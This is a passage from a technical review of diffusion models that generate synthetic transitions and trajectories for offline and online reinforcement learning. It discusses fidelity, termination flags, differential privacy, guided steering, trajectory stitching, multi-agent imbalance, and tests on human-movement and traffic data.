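Lu and colleagues compared generated transitions with a simulator in this way, using a model trained on 15% of the walker's medium-replay data. They also measured how far each synthetic transition lay from its nearest recorded one. This distance matters because a model that memorised its training data would have no dynamics error. SynthER's samples were generally further from the data than copies with added noise, but they followed the simulator's dynamics much more closely.

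Low dynamics error doesn't show whether a generator has the right mode weights, since a generator that sends every robot left can obey the laws of motion perfectly. Measuring it also requires a simulator, which doesn't exist for hospital patients. All of these tests apply to one transition at a time unless the researcher repeats them on whole runs. *Treatment Stitching with Schrödinger Bridge for Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that SynthER is also limited to single transitions.

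### The end-of-episode flag

The rare termination flag is hard for SynthER to model, and mistakes in this one variable can do a lot of damage. Value-based algorithms train on targets of the form

target = r + γ × (1 − flag) × (value of the next state)

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99. The value of its state is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 if it never falls, but the correct target for a step that ends in a fall is just 1. When the generator leaves out the terminal flag, the target also includes the discounted value of the fallen state. No recorded run continues from that state, so the value network's estimate is an extrapolation and may be close to 100. Training then gives the agent little incentive to stay upright.

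False termination flags cause the opposite error. If 1% of ordinary steps carry one, the effective discount becomes 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.98, and the value of steady walking drops from 100 to about 50.

The fidelity scores would not show either problem clearly. If 0.5% of the walker's real transitions had a flag and the synthetic ones had none, the marginal score would fall by about 0.0001.

FaST predicts the termination flag with a separate classifier made of 50 decision trees. Decision trees suit D4RL's robots, whose episodes end when a quantity such as torso height crosses a fixed limit. Campa and colleagues set the classifier's cut-off so that the share of flagged transitions matches the real data. This guarantees the right number of endings, but not that they occur in the right places.

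### Private copies

A synthetic copy can also stand in for a private dataset. At a security conference in February 2026, Gong, Liu and colleagues, in *PrivORL*, presented a generator with a formal privacy guarantee called *differential privacy*. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of possible outputs O, it requires that

P(output from D is in O) ≤ e^ε × P(output from D′ is in O) + δ

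ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget gives stronger protection. With ε = 1, one record can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most 2.7. With ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, which is a weak guarantee in theory. The second number, δ, is a small allowance for failure, here one in a million.

They first train a diffusion model on public data from similar tasks, such as other mazes, and replace some of that data with unusual synthetic samples to make the output more varied. They then train the model on the private data, limiting how much any one example can change the network's weights and adding random noise to every update.

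The returns below are averages over the same three algorithms, with agents trained on a million synthetic transitions.

| Task | Real data | ε = 10 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three mazes | 78.6 | 69.3 | 51.9 |
| Kitchen | 22.7 | 13.2 | 6.7 |
| Halfcheetah | 52.5 | 43.6 | 30.4 |

These results are far better than those of earlier private methods, the best of which averaged 18.9 in the mazes at ε = 10. The private data also matter, since IQL agents trained on samples from the public stage alone scored 6.6 to 7.8 in the mazes. For halfcheetah, the longer version of *PrivORL* (2025) shows agents learning slightly more slowly on synthetic data but reaching a similar peak with TD3+BC.

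The experiment is another example of fidelity scores being a poor guide to return. Adding privacy at ε = 10 lowered the marginal score by only about 0.03 on average, but it reduced agents' return by 7.0 points. The private halfcheetah data had a marginal score of 0.949, lower than the 0.959 of the earlier GAN on the same dataset, yet TD3+BC scored 45.2 on the private data and 24.3 on the GAN's. The two studies trained their agents differently, but the reversal is still large.

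Gong and colleagues tested the protection with an attack in which someone with access to the model tries to tell whether a given transition was in the training data. At a false positive rate of 10%, the attack identified 96% of the halfcheetah training transitions without privacy protection and 11% at ε = 10. Random guessing would identify 10%. An ordinary diffusion model of transitions can therefore reveal which transitions it was trained on.

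The privacy guarantee in these tests covers single transitions. A patient who contributes 100 of them has much weaker protection, because the budgets add up to 100ε. Gong and colleagues also built a version that protects whole trajectories, but its agents scored an average of only 41.8 in the mazes at ε = 10.

Privacy for whole trajectories also conflicts with copying rare modes. Suppose only one person in a dataset took the right-hand route, and a model trained without that person would never generate it. By the inequality above, a model trained with that person can generate it with probability at most δ, or one in a million. The guarantee is intended to impose this limit, but as a result a strongly private copy cannot reproduce every rare behaviour in the original.

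### Synthetic experience for a teacher

Some agents learn from data that are very slow to collect. In *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026) train a teacher agent to choose practice environments for a student agent. The teacher's state is a list of the student's scores on 10 or 15 test environments, and its action is to choose settings, such as gravity and wind for a lunar lander. Each teacher transition requires a whole round of student training, so 50 students with 50 environments each yield only 2,500 transitions.

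The diffusion model adds to the teacher's real experience by predicting a student's next scores from its current scores and randomly chosen environment settings. A formula then computes the teacher's reward from the change in scores. Because the settings are random, the synthetic data copy how students respond to environments but not which environments the teacher chose. Students did better when their teacher had both synthetic and real experience than when it had only real experience, in a lunar lander, a walking task and a maze, with five runs of each.

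Li and colleagues say their model can capture skewness and multimodality, but their test could not show this. They produced artificial "real" scores with a neural network and added Gaussian noise of three sizes. For any given state and action, the correct distribution was therefore a single symmetric peak, and the diffusion model reproduced it well. A better test would use a student who either masters a jump or fails to, so that the distribution of the student's next scores has two peaks.

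### Adding synthetic data during online learning

Lu and colleagues also used SynthER with agents that collect their own data. After every 10,000 real steps, they updated the diffusion model on the real replay buffer and generated a million new transitions. The agent then trained on equal shares of real and synthetic data. Because the diffusion model never trained on its own samples, its errors could not build up from one round to the next.

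The extra data let a standard algorithm, SAC, make 20 updates per real step instead of one. On most of six simulated robots, SAC with the extra data learned at least as fast as REDQ, an algorithm designed for frequent updates. Training took about 21 hours on the longer tasks, slightly less than REDQ but roughly ten times as long as ordinary SAC. The method therefore makes sense when real steps are hard to collect and computing time is plentiful. According to *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025), a later method that guides generation towards the most useful transitions learns faster still.

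Frequent updates usually harm SAC, and researchers disagree about why. Lu and colleagues point to overfitting and to value estimates that are too high. *MAD-TD* (2024) attributes the harm to wrong values for actions that the current policy would take but that the buffer doesn't contain. It adds a small amount of model-generated data that follows the current policy. SynthER imitates the whole buffer, including data from old policies, so it does not target those actions. If *MAD-TD* is right, SynthER helps only to the extent that its samples happen to include those actions.

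Generated data can also make online learning worse. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, studied MBPO, an older method that generates transitions with a learned dynamics model and often does worse than SAC alone. They traced this partly to scale, as the model's errors on the next state were so much larger than its errors on the reward that it hardly learned the reward. SynthER rescales every continuous variable to the same spread, which should reduce this problem.

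### Why copies could help

A generator trained only on a dataset has no information about the environment beyond what the dataset contains. If it reproduced the recorded transitions exactly, sampling from it would be the same as resampling the dataset. Any benefit must come from how the generator fills the gaps between recorded transitions, or from how the agent trains on the generated data.

For small datasets, the evidence better supports the explanation that SynthER fills gaps in the data. In the simulator comparison, its new transitions were both further from the data and more accurate than noisy copies, which suggests that it learned some of the walker's dynamics. Score smoothing, which also causes mode interpolation, probably helps it fill the gaps.

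The new samples also reduce repetition. In a million updates of 256 transitions each, an agent with 60,000 transitions trains on each one about 4,300 times. With 5 million synthetic transitions, it trains on each about 50 times, so it has less opportunity to overfit to any one. This would explain why the benefit mostly disappears on full datasets, where Lu and colleagues found no clear gain from an equal mix of real and synthetic data. *Improving Generalization and Robustness in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Boundary-Aware Data Augmentation* (2026) reports only marginal gains on full D4RL datasets from a different way of adding data.

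Lu and colleagues suggest that synthetic data also make larger agents worthwhile. They trained TD3+BC with larger batches and about six times as many network weights. Its average score on the walking and running datasets rose from 59.0 to 65.9 with synthetic data, but only to 59.5 with real data, which is consistent with large networks overfitting to the real data. IQL and EDAC did not improve with larger networks, so this explanation may apply only to TD3+BC.

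None of these effects improves the behaviour in the data. On the medium halfcheetah dataset, TD3+BC scored 48.2 when trained on real data, 48.2 on SynthER's samples and 48.0 on FaST's samples. Campa and colleagues also used the hopper medium-replay data to estimate how much better or worse each action was than the usual one in its state. The estimates for FaST's samples had almost the same distribution as those for the real data, including for bad actions.

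## Training agents on trajectories steered away from the dataset

A generator that reproduces a dataset faithfully also reproduces its bad behaviour. Researchers who want better agents therefore shift the distribution so that the generator produces more of the rare good trajectories, or new combinations of recorded ones.

Steered trajectories are not meant to match the dataset, so a high return is poor evidence that the model has learned the original modes and skewness. For instance, if one run in ten succeeds in the dataset, the return is strongly skewed. A generator steered to raise the success rate to one in two removes that skewness by design.

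### How guidance changes mode weights

Guidance changes the distribution during sampling by adding a term to the score. Let y be a property of a trajectory, such as a high return. By Bayes' rule,

p(x|y) ∝ p(x) × p(y|x)

Taking the gradient of the logarithm gives

score given y = score + ∇ log p(y|x)

In *classifier guidance*, a separate network learns to predict y from noisy trajectories and supplies the second term. Users often multiply that term by a strength λ. On clean data, the sum of the two terms is then the score of a distribution proportional to p(x) × p(y|x)^λ.

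*Classifier-free guidance* does without the separate network. Bayes' rule also gives p(y|x) ∝ p(x|y)/p(x), so the extra term equals the score with the label minus the score without it. Substituting this gives

guided score = λ × (score with label) + (1 − λ) × (score without label)

This is the earlier formula for labels with w = λ − 1, so the label has no effect on sampling at λ = 0 and an unamplified effect at λ = 1.

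Suppose the left-hand path through the room has a 0.2 chance of having the wanted property and the right-hand path has a 0.8 chance. Each unit of guidance strength then multiplies the odds of taking the right-hand path over the left by 0.8/0.2 = 4.

| Guidance strength λ | Left-hand route | Right-hand route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 30% |
| 1 | 37% | 63% |
| 2 | 13% | 87% |
| 3 | 4% | 96% |

A real guided sampler only approximates these weights. At λ = 1, the sum of the two terms is the correct score at every noise level, provided the classifier is exact on noisy data. At other strengths, the sum is correct only on clean data, because raising a probability to a power and then averaging over noise does not give the same result as averaging first and then raising to the power. At λ = 3, the reweighted paths have a mean position of 1.86, which an exact denoiser would predict at very high noise,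 but the guided score gives 3.18, well past the right-hand route. Anyone who needs particular proportions has to check them by counting the generated paths in each mode.

### Guidance from the agent's own policy

As an offline agent improves, it starts to prefer actions that the dataset rarely contains, and its value estimates for those actions become unreliable. An older remedy is to learn a model that predicts one step at a time and let the agent act inside it. The model's errors compound, so these simulated runs usually last no more than about five steps and stay close to the recorded states where they begin.

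Jackson, Matthews and colleagues (2024), in *Policy-Guided Diffusion*, generate 16-step trajectories in one piece and guide them towards the actions of the *target policy*, the one in training. By the product formula for p(τ), the target policy and the behaviour policy give a trajectory different probabilities only through their action choices:

p_target(τ) = p_data(τ) × [π_target(a₀|s₀) / π_behaviour(a₀|s₀)] × [π_target(a₁|s₁) / π_behaviour(a₁|s₁)] × …

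The score for the target policy is therefore the data score, plus the gradient of log π_target for each action, minus the gradient of log π_behaviour. The behaviour policy is usually unknown, so Jackson and colleagues leave out the last term. At strength λ, the sampler then aims for

p_data(τ) × [π_target(a₀|s₀) × π_target(a₁|s₁) × …]^λ

They call this a regularised version of the target distribution, because a trajectory has to be plausible under both policies. If the choice of side in the room is treated as a single action and the target policy goes right 80% of the time, exact sampling from that policy would send 80% of paths right. By the same arithmetic as in the table, policy guidance at λ = 1 sends 63% right, so the synthetic data stays closer to what the dataset supports.

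In practice, the method applies guidance only to the actions and relies on the denoiser to adjust the states. It also computes the gradient at the predicted clean trajectory, rescales it to length 1 and weakens it in later steps. These departures from the formula made sampling more stable, but λ = 1 no longer corresponds exactly to the reweighting above.

Jackson and colleagues compared the dynamics error of their model, trained on the medium halfcheetah data, with that of PETS, a set of one-step models. They used target policies trained on random, medium and expert data. At λ = 1, the guided actions were about as likely under each policy as those in the PETS runs, and the guided trajectories had lower dynamics error over 16 steps for all three policies. PETS had much higher error for the random and expert policies than for the medium one, while the error of the guided trajectories hardly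 depended on the policy.

The returns are less clear-cut. On nine walking and running datasets (random, medium and medium-replay), TD3+BC averaged 44.5 with real data, 41.1 with unguided synthetic data and 49.5 with guided data. Two datasets account for nearly all of the gain over real data. On one of them, hopper medium-replay, the score rose from 58.6 to 91.9. IQL gained only one point, from 46.9 to 47.9. In the mazes, TD3+BC rose from 73.1 to 99.0, with a standard error of 14.5. None of these comparisons includes agents trained on PETS runs, so it is unclear how much the lower dynamics error contributes to returns.

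### Raising the return of recorded runs

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *GTA*, start from recorded trajectories instead of pure noise. GTA (Generative Trajectory Augmentation) works in four steps:

1. Take a piece of a recorded trajectory, with its states, actions and rewards.
2. Add noise up to a chosen fraction μ of the full noising process.
3. Multiply the return recorded from that point on by a factor α, such as 1.3.
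4. Denoise with classifier-free guidance, using the raised return as the label.

The setting μ determines how much of the original path is kept. In the room, a path noised to σ = 1 and denoised without guidance keeps its route 97% of the time, compared with 66% at σ = 4. These figures match those for two copies of a half-finished sample, because the original path and the new one are both possible clean versions of the same noisy path. GTA can therefore improve a run within its mode when there is little noise, but it rarely moves the run to another mode unless there is a lot of noise, in which case guidance can also change the mode weights.

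This fits what Lee and colleagues found on halfcheetah. More noise helped on the medium dataset, where every run has room for improvement. On medium-expert, which already contains expert runs, μ = 0.25 worked best and higher values lowered the score. Setting the target return to a multiple of each run's own return also produced a wider range of rewards than using one fixed high target, which concentrated rewards near the dataset's maximum.

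GTA raised TD3+BC's score on the medium halfcheetah dataset from 48.4 to 57.8, a gain that faithful copies of the data could not provide. It raised the average score over the nine medium, medium-replay and medium-expert datasets from 76.9 to 84.6 for TD3+BC and from 78.5 to 86.1 for IQL. The SynthER baseline averaged 78.6 with TD3+BC and 82.0 with IQL. Another algorithm, MCQ, improved only from 84.5 to 85.9 with GTA.

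Part of the gain depends on the settings. TD3+BC averaged 79.9 with the same cautious settings (μ = 0.25 and α = 1.1) on all nine datasets. Stronger settings did better on weak datasets, but finding the best ones by trial requires running agents in the environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid.

Lee and colleagues also found that generating single transitions, instead of trajectories of more than 16 steps, raised the dynamics error at least fivefold.

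Policy-guided diffusion and GTA, both from 2024, are hard to rank against later methods. Lee and colleagues describe policy-guided diffusion but did not test it. RTDiff and BiTrajDiff, two generators from 2025, were compared with other baselines, so their results do not show whether they improve on either method.

### Joining trajectories

A dataset may contain parts of a good run but no complete one. For example, one robot may stop halfway across a room, while another starts beyond an obstacle and reaches the finish. An offline algorithm can combine their runs if they pass through similar states, but if the runs are far apart, it has no data for the gap between them.

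Li, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DiffStitch*, generate the missing part. Their method picks a low-reward trajectory and a high-reward one, then connects the end of the first to the start of the second:

1. A diffusion model generates up to about 100 future states from the end of the low-reward trajectory.
2. The generated state most similar to the start of the high-reward trajectory determines how many steps the bridge needs.
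3. With both ends fixed, the diffusion model fills in that number of states.
4. One network infers the action between each pair of states, and another predicts the reward.
5. A third network predicts each next state from the state and action. If any prediction is too far from the generated state, the method discards the bridge.

Estimating the length matters because a bridge that is too short would require the robot to jump between states. In tests on the hopper, a fixed length of 40 steps usually did worse than an estimated length, and sometimes lowered the score below that of the original data.

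Across the nine walking and running datasets, DiffStitch raised IQL's score from 79.5 to 83.8 and TD3+BC's from 75.4 to 80.2. SynthER, which imitates the dataset without steering, reached 83.1 and 75.8 in the same tests, so DiffStitch had a clear advantage over it only with TD3+BC.

The joined trajectories work only as a supplement to real data. On halfcheetah medium-expert, agents trained on them alone scored about 0, while a mixture of four parts real data to one part synthetic gave TD3+BC its best score, 96.0, compared with 94.3 for real data alone. Li and colleagues suggest that the synthetic data are too noisy to use alone.

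### Impossible trajectories with high values

The main objection to all these methods is that an impossible trajectory may look better than any real one. Suppose a robot approaching the block needs 60 more steps to reach the finish by a recorded route. With γ = 0.99, the value of its state is about 0.99⁶⁰ = 0.55. A generated path straight through the block takes only 50 steps, which raises the value to 0.61. No recorded robot drove straight at the block, so no real transition contradicts this estimate, and an agent that chooses the action with the highest value will crash.

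A few such samples can be enough, and guidance increases their number. If 0.1% of unguided samples cut through the block, and the model gives them a 0.8 chance of a high return compared with 0.2 for the rest, guidance at strength 3 would raise their share to about 6%. A small amount of mode interpolation that might be acceptable in a faithful copy of the dataset is therefore more dangerous in steered data.

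*RTDiff* (Yang and Wang, 2025) tries to make these errors harmless by generating trajectories backwards. Its model starts from a recorded state and generates ten steps that could have led to it. The direction matters because the training target for a state's value includes the value of the next state.

A forward trajectory can lead from a state in the dataset to one outside it, whose value the network must extrapolate. If that estimate is too high, it raises the estimated value of the first state and draws the agent towards the second. A backward trajectory leads from states outside the dataset to one in it, so its errors mostly affect the estimated values of states that the agent never visits.

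In the room, a path generated backward from beyond the block might begin inside the block. This does no harm, since a robot is never there to choose an action. If the path extends further back, to the near side of the block, the agent again learns from it that driving into the block leads to the finish. Reversal therefore reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. In D4RL's largest simple maze, 2.7% of RTDiff's transitions went from familiar to unfamiliar states, compared with 11.2% for forward generation, or 18.2% when the researchers also applied their test for unfamiliar states.

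RTDiff decides where to cut a generated trajectory by grouping the recorded states into clusters and measuring how far each generated state lies from the nearest cluster. It drops the rest of the trajectory once that distance exceeds 1.5 times the largest distance between any recorded state and its nearest cluster.

The most useful experiment changes only the direction and length of the generated trajectories. The table gives the average gain in score over real data for three mazes and three kitchen datasets.

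| Added trajectories | IQL | TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|
| Backward (RTDiff) | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Forward, same settings | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Forward, 3 steps | 6.0 | 6.5 |

Forward trajectories helped more when they were short, which fits the argument about unfamiliar states. Backward trajectories were less accurate than SynthER's transitions, with 1.6 to 2.5 times the dynamics error in the mazes, but they usually gave larger gains, so where an error occurs may matter more than its size.

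The earlier *ATraDiff* (Yang and Wang, 2024) generates whole trajectories forward in time, mainly for agents that collect their own data. In the mazes, it raised the scores of the offline algorithm CQL by 6 to 8 points, while RTDiff raised them by 8 to 12. Cutting off unfamiliar states in ATraDiff's trajectories hardly helped.

However, the RTDiff paper reports the same gains and standard deviations for CQL as for IQL on all nine ant-maze and kitchen datasets, both for RTDiff and for SynthER. Two different algorithms would almost never match so exactly, so at least one set of figures is probably a copying error. The comparison of directions relies partly on the same kitchen figures and needs independent replication.

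### Both directions at once

*BiTrajDiff* (Qing, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains two diffusion models, one to generate the states that follow a given state and one to generate the states that precede it. Both start from the same recorded state, so their outputs join there without a separate bridge. Other networks then infer the actions and rewards, as in DiffStitch.

In the room, BiTrajDiff could generate a new path into a recorded state beside the block and a new path out of it, joining two points that no recorded run connected. The combined trajectories were further from the recorded ones than trajectories generated in a single direction, with similar dynamics error. But the forward half can still lead into unfamiliar states, so BiTrajDiff loses some of the protection of backward generation and relies on filters instead.

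GTA, DiffStitch, RTDiff and BiTrajDiff all have results for the same nine walking and running datasets. The table gives average scores from each method's own paper, first with real data and then with augmented data. RTDiff's averages combine its reported gains with its real-data scores.

| Method | IQL | TD3+BC | SynthER in the same paper (IQL, TD3+BC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 78.5 → 86.1 | 76.9 → 84.6 | 82.0, 78.6 |
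| DiffStitch | 79.5 → 83.8 | 75.4 → 80.2 | 83.1, 75.8 |
| RTDiff | 81.6 → 86.2 | 76.4 → 80.5 | 85.7, 79.5 |
| BiTrajDiff | 77.5 → 85.5 | 75.1 → 83.5 | 83.8, 80.2 |

Only figures within the same row come from nearly the same protocol. With IQL, the score on real data alone varies by 4 points between papers, more than the gap between the best and worst final scores. The number of training runs per score also varies, from three for DiffStitch to eight for GTA. Only the BiTrajDiff paper lists several of the other methods beside its own, but its DiffStitch scores are identical to those in the DiffStitch paper, which suggests that they were copied rather than rerun. Some of the averages in the BiTrajDiff paper also don't match the individual scores.

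The disagreement is worse in the smallest ant maze, where Lee and colleagues found that SynthER cut IQL's score from 58.8 to 17.1, whereas Yang and Wang report a gain of 4.9. Differences this large must come from how the researchers ran the baseline. The evidence suggests that steering often helps, but it does not establish which method steers best.

### What filters can catch

The filters fall into two groups. Dynamics checks, as in DiffStitch, use a learned model to test whether the action leads to the next state. Outlier checks test whether a state resembles the recorded ones. For this, BiTrajDiff uses an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and treats points that are quickly separated from the rest as outliers. BiTrajDiff then keeps only the trajectories with the highest predicted return.

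Each group misses errors that the other could find. If the room's dataset contains no crashes, a dynamics model cannot learn that the block is solid. A path through the block at normal speed would pass the dynamics check because every small movement looks ordinary. An outlier check would probably reject that path because no recorded position lies inside the block. But the outlier check could accept a path that jumps from one recorded route to the other in a single step, which a dynamics check would catch.

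Filtering also changes mode weights. A rare but valid route has few recorded neighbours, so an outlier check is more likely to remove it. Keeping only high-return trajectories then removes slower routes, even when they are the only ones available in some conditions. This may be acceptable for improving an agent, but the filtered data no longer show how often each behaviour occurs.

Experiments suggest that filtering helps but is sensitive to its threshold. DiffStitch did better with its dynamics check than without it in every hopper test. On halfcheetah medium-expert, though, TD3+BC scored 93.8, 96.0, 91.7 and 94.4 as Li and colleagues loosened the threshold across four settings, and only one of these scores was clearly better than the 94.3 it reached on real data alone. For RTDiff with CQL in the smallest maze, the gain was 12.3 points with a distance limit of 1.5 but only 4.1 with a limit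 of 2.

### Teams with one competent agent

Data from teams can also be unbalanced within a single trajectory, which may contain both good and bad behaviour. In a football match, one player may play well while the rest of the team does not. Selecting the best matches will not separate that player's actions from the others'. CODA, the generator of joint trajectories mentioned earlier, is part of this work on cooperating agents.

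*Efficient Multi-Agent Offline Coordination via Diffusion-based Trajectory Stitching* (Yuan, Bian et al., 2025) introduces MADiTS, a method meant to repair such trajectories one agent at a time. MADiTS generates observations for the whole team, conditioned on a high return. One network infers the actions, and another predicts the observations that should follow. The method cuts the segment where the predicted and generated observations disagree, then generates again.

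The method then uses integrated gradients to estimate how much each agent contributes to the team's predicted reward. Integrated gradients add up how the prediction changes as each input moves from a baseline value to its actual value. If an agent contributes little, the method regenerates that agent's part while holding the others fixed.

Yuan and colleagues tested this on three simulated tasks in which one agent acted at random throughout each run, and the whole team occasionally did so for a few steps. The average score across three learning algorithms was 27.0 with the original data, 45.8 with the added trajectories, and 53.2 with balanced expert data. Removing the dynamics check lowered the returns of behaviour cloning on all three tasks.

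The most direct test of correcting an imbalanced dataset comes from *Boosting Offline MARL under Imbalanced Datasets via Compositional Diffusion Models*, a May 2026 conference paper by Li, Hu and colleagues. In each recorded run, one randomly chosen agent followed an expert policy and the others acted at random. The goal was to generate runs in which every agent behaves like an expert, although the dataset contains no such runs.

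Their method, CODI, first asks a language model to pick the best agent in a sample of trajectory segments, less than 10% of the data. A small network learns to imitate these judgments and labels the rest. A diffusion model then trains with the labels, some of them hidden at random. Asking it directly for "all agents are good" would mean using a combination of labels that it has almost never seen. CODI instead adds a separate guidance term for each agent:

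ε̂(x) + w₁ × [ε̂(x | agent 1 is good) − ε̂(x)] + w₂ × [ε̂(x | agent 2 is good) − ε̂(x)] + …

Here ε̂ is the predicted noise, and each labelled prediction is also conditioned on a high target return. If the labels were independent given the trajectory, this would favour trajectories in which every agent is likely to be good. Reweighting this dataset could not produce such a trajectory, because only one agent is good in each recorded run. CODI therefore depends on the network combining behaviours that never occurred together in the data. The same ability led an image model to draw two squares when its training images never had more than one.

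Li and colleagues report that CODI recovers 63% of the gap between the imbalanced dataset's average return and the balanced expert team's return. Scores are scaled so that 0 is the dataset's average and 1 is the expert team's return. The mean covers 16 combinations of four tasks and four learning algorithms. Because a few extreme failures affect it strongly, the table also gives the median.

| Training data | Mean | Median |
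|---|---|---|
| Imbalanced data only | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| With MADiTS | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| With CODI, all labels in one condition | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| With CODI, true expert labels | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| With CODI | 0.63 | 0.62 |

The medians support using separate guidance terms, since using the same labels in a single condition gave no improvement over the original data. Ordinary offline learning already recovered more than a third of the gap in the median case, so CODI's own contribution is closer to a quarter than to 63%. Li and colleagues conclude from the means that the language model's labels work better than the true ones. That difference comes almost entirely from one combination, in which the true labels led to a score of −2.07 and the language model's labels to 0.93. Without it, the two averages are 0.62 and 0.61.

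CODI still improved on the dataset's average return when the team grew from three agents to four and five, but by a smaller margin. The other augmentation methods fell below that average with the larger teams. Li and colleagues note that their approach assumes better individual behaviour makes a better team, which may not hold when individual and collective interests conflict.

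## Evidence from traffic, human movement and physical robots

D4RL's robots are simulated, and its designers chose which policies to mix. In data recorded in the real world, skew and multiple modes arise without anyone designing them. Most trips are short and a few are very long, cars are stationary much of the time, near-collisions are rare, and drivers leave the same junction by different roads.

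Researchers have tried diffusion models on data from human movement, traffic and robots, and each is suited to a different test. Records of human movement are plentiful enough to compare generated and real distributions in detail, but they contain no rewards for an agent to learn from. With traffic data, researchers can check whether the generated paths of several vehicles fit together, and they could in principle train a driving policy in a simulator built from the data. Robots allow the most direct test of usefulness, because researchers can train a policy on generated data and test it on hardware. But hardware trials are slow, and 10 or 20 per task are too few to measure the shape of a distribution.

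### Human movement

*GeoGen* (Xu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) generates check-ins, the records people leave when they share their location in an app. The data come from New York, Tokyo, Austin and Stockholm. Each trajectory lists the places one person visited, and when, over one week (six weeks in Stockholm). The paper excludes trajectories with five or fewer visits, which removes the low end of the distribution of visit counts before training.

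Check-ins are hard for a diffusion model to generate because they come at irregular times, vary in number and can happen only at particular places. GeoGen therefore works in two stages. It first divides the period into slots of a few hours, replaces the check-ins in each slot with their average position and their number, and fills empty slots by interpolating between neighbours. A diffusion model learns to generate these regular sequences, and a transformer then turns each one into a list of actual places and times.

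The averaging can place someone who visited both banks of a river in the middle of the water, much as regression steers the room robot into the block. The transformer reduces this error because it can output only places that exist.

Xu and colleagues compared four quantities: the total distance between successive check-ins, the radius over which a person's visits spread, the time between check-ins, and the number of visits. For each they calculated the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between the real distribution P and the generated distribution Q. With M as the average of the two,

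divergence = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The result is 0 for identical distributions and, with logarithms to base 2, 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The table gives the average over the four quantities for GeoGen and three of the eight generators it competed with.

| Generator | New York | Tokyo | Austin | Stockholm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGen | 0.085 | 0.065 | 0.096 | 0.176 |
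| ControlTraj (diffusion) | 0.262 | 0.140 | 0.190 | 0.341 |
| DiffTraj (diffusion) | 0.140 | 0.334 | 0.277 | 0.374 |
| MoveSim (GAN) | 0.223 | 0.201 | 0.260 | 0.226 |

GeoGen had the lowest divergence in 13 of the 16 comparisons. In Tokyo, its divergence was 0.015 for distance, compared with 0.049 for the next best generator, and 0.120 for the number of visits, compared with 0.216.

DiffTraj, which uses a diffusion model alone, generates a fixed number of evenly timed points. Its score for the number of visits in Tokyo was 0.744, the worst of the nine generators. In GeoGen, a transformer sets the final number and timing of visits, so GeoGen's good scores on those two quantities are only indirect evidence about diffusion.

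The transformer's method also restricts the shape of the waiting-time distribution it can produce. It draws each waiting time from an exponential distribution whose rate depends on earlier visits. A mixture of many exponentials can be very skewed, but its density always falls as the wait gets longer. If many people check in at the same café every morning, the real waiting times have a second peak near 24 hours, which this method cannot reproduce.

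It is unknown whether GeoGen reproduces rare long trips. Xu and colleagues plotted cumulative curves for Tokyo, on which GeoGen stays closest to the real data, but they did not test the tail separately. Their distance measure also adds up a whole week of travel, so several medium trips can give the same total as one long trip. Leaving out the 1% of people who travelled furthest would raise the divergence by only about 0.005, a third of GeoGen's best score. Trip lengths may well have heavy tails, which Gaussian noise handles worst.

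To test whether their synthetic data was useful, Xu and colleagues used it to train a model that predicts a person's next check-in, then tested the model on real data. In New York, its location error was 9.21, compared with 7.01 for a model trained on real data and 10.28 for one trained on data from the next best generator. Training on synthetic data instead of real data raised the timing error by 20% in New York and 50% in Tokyo.

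Neither this test nor the four matching distributions shows that an agent trained on the data would do well. A generator could produce a mirror image of the city without changing any of the four quantities, but a taxi dispatcher trained on that data would send cars to the wrong side of town. An agent also has to learn what would have happened if it had acted differently, which a list of check-ins doesn't show.

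### Traffic

A synthetic driving scene needs vehicles in plausible places, on paths that suit the road and one another. *Path Diffuser* (Lee, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) uses two diffusion models to generate such scenes. The first takes a map and a number of vehicles and generates each vehicle's position, heading and speed. The second generates the next six seconds of movement for all the vehicles, guided by candidate paths that follow nearby lanes at various constant speeds and sideways offsets.

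The models were trained and tested on Argoverse 2, a large collection of recorded city driving. The table compares their starting positions with those from an earlier diffusion design.

| Starting positions | Recorded | Earlier design | Path Diffuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | 0.70% | 17.16% | 6.09% |
| Off-road rate | 0.10% | 4.26% | 5.77% |
| Divergence in distance to nearest vehicle | – | 0.29 | 0.15 |
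| Divergence in speed | – | 0.04 | 0.13 |

Path Diffuser reduced collisions by almost two thirds, but they were still nearly nine times as common as in the recordings. It also matched speeds less well. City speeds have a peak at zero because some vehicles are waiting, so one possible cause is that the model generated the wrong share of stationary cars.

Lee and colleagues tested the movement model by starting it from recorded positions, so the errors in the table did not affect the results. The collision rate was then 2.01%, close to the 1.82% in the recordings, and the off-road rate was 5.69%, close to the recorded 5.49%. A plain diffusion baseline had a lower off-road rate, 5.14%, because most of its vehicles hardly moved. Its vehicles finished an average of 21.61 metres from where the real vehicles ended up, compared with 7.16 metres for Path Diffuser.

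Lee and colleagues' measure of diversity is weak. They treat larger distances from the recorded paths and a looser fit to the map as signs that the model generates plausible alternatives, but by the first criterion, the baseline with the stationary cars is the most diverse model they tested. It would be more informative to count how many generated vehicles go left, right and straight on at a junction, as with the robot's routes.

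The lane-following candidates helped on unfamiliar roads. When Lee and colleagues bent the maps, Path Diffuser's vehicles ended an average of 1.52 metres from the lane centre, compared with 1.90 metres without the candidates and 2.48 metres for the baseline. Lee and colleagues did not train a driving policy on the generated scenes, and they left closed-loop tests, in which the simulation continues from its own output, to future work.

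Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built MDG (masked denoising generation), a larger simulator that runs in a closed loop. It executes a short piece of the predicted future, then generates again from the new positions. During training, each vehicle has its own noise level at each time step, so some vehicles may be almost clean and others very noisy, and the network learns to fill in the noisy ones from the rest. It outputs accelerations and turning rates, which a model of vehicle motion converts into positions. Huang and colleagues report competitive results on two standard benchmarks, Waymo Sim Agents for simulated traffic and nuPlan for planning.

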